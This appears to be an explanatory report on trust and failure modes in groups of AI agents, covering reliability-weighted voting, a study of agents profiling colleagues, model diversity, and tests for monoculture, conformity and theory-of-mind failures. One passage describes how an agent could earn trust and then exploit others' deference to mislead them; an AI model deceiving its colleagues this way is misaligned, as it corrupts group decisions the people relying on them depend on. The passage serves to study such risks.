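An agent can judge other agents by their past answers instead of giving them all the same fixed level of trust, and in principle it should weight their votes accordingly. Ai and colleagues proved that, for a question with two possible answers and independent errors, the best weight for a model that is right with probability *x* is ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, so it should outvote five models that are right 60% of the time, which get 0.41 each.

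Language models don't reliably learn from a transcript which colleagues to trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song et al. (2026) trained small models to answer questions after seeing two colleagues' past and current answers. In the past answers, one colleague had always been right and the other always wrong. When the two switched roles on the current question, one model's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had made little use of their history. When both colleagues were wrong on the current question, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

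Zhou et al. therefore split the task into two stages. The agent first sees only its colleagues' past answers, writes a profile of each colleague and names the most reliable, so it can't base its trust on how persuasive their current answers sound. It then sees the current question and answers along with its profiles. The table gives accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when the agent saw its colleagues' answers but not their reasoning. In the misleading groups, one colleague was always right and three gave plausible wrong answers. In the ordinary groups, four different models, one of them strong, all tried to answer correctly.

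| Model | Alone | Misleading group, no history | Misleading group, profiles | Ordinary group, no history | Ordinary group, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 91.1% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 85.6% |

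Profiles helped every model in the misleading groups. In ordinary groups, the gains were only one to four questions out of 90, and Gemini 3 Pro answered two fewer correctly. The misleading groups also suit the method unusually well, because an agent would score 100% by finding the reliable colleague and copying its answers.

The same deference is a weakness when a reliable colleague makes mistakes. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, another model that used profiles, fell by more than 40% when this happened. An agent could exploit this deference by earning trust first. Li and colleagues give the example of the party game Werewolf, where one hidden wolf accuses another so that the villagers will believe it later. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk and leave the study of changes in reliability to future work.

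The history, as Zhou and colleagues define it, contains past questions and answers but not the correct answers. The agent has to judge for itself who was right, so another agent that shares its misconceptions will look reliable to it.

### Using different base models

Running agents on different base models can make their errors less correlated, but it can also reduce the group's accuracy. Suppose a strong model misses 10% of faults, and a developer adds two different models that each miss 30%. Even if their errors are independent, the majority now misses 13%, more than the strong model alone. If the added models each miss only 20%, the majority misses 7%. The developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by using Ai and colleagues' weights, but the strong model would then always outvote two models that miss 30%, so adding them would never change the group's decision.

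Using models from different developers does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Reid and colleagues point out that such models often share training data, design and training methods. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the Gemini models gained little in ordinary groups because the strong model in the group was also a Gemini model, with much the same knowledge. This explanation is consistent with the case for diversity, but they did not test it. A proper test would compare decisions by groups of copies of one model with decisions by mixed groups whose members are equally accurate alone.

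### Finding out which failure a group has

These safeguards address different errors, so a developer needs to know which errors a group makes. Reid and colleagues treat three of these errors as separate failure modes. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models make the same mistake without influencing each other. In conformity bias, agents accept and reinforce an error that one of them has introduced. In deficient theory of mind, an agent misjudges what others know, want or will do, and may fail to pass on something they need.

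In one example, a shop's forecasting agent predicts a surge in demand for retro games consoles. The stock agent orders a huge number at the same moment as the pricing agent raises the price by 250%. Customers stop buying, and the consoles fill the warehouse. This happens because each agent failed to consider what the other would do, not because one conformed to the other.

Reid and colleagues propose a different test for each failure:

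- **Monoculture:** give every agent the same unfamiliar cases separately, and measure how similar their answers are.
- **Conformity:** ask an agent factual questions with invented answers from its colleagues, and measure how often it abandons a correct answer. Then vary how many colleagues agree, to find the point at which it gives way.
- **Theory of mind:** before each action, have every agent write down what it expects the others to do, and compare these forecasts with what they actually do.

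These proposals are for finding problems, and the report leaves remedies to the organisations that run the agents. The conformity test also needs a second version in which the agent's colleagues are right, because an agent that never changes its mind would pass the first.

Testing each failure separately can also miss pluralistic ignorance, which combines conformity with a false belief about others. When Ruth and Karl met at the noodle bar, each had correctly predicted where the other would go, so both would have passed the theory-of-mind test. Catching their mistake would also require asking each of them what the other wanted and comparing the answers with preferences both had recorded in private.
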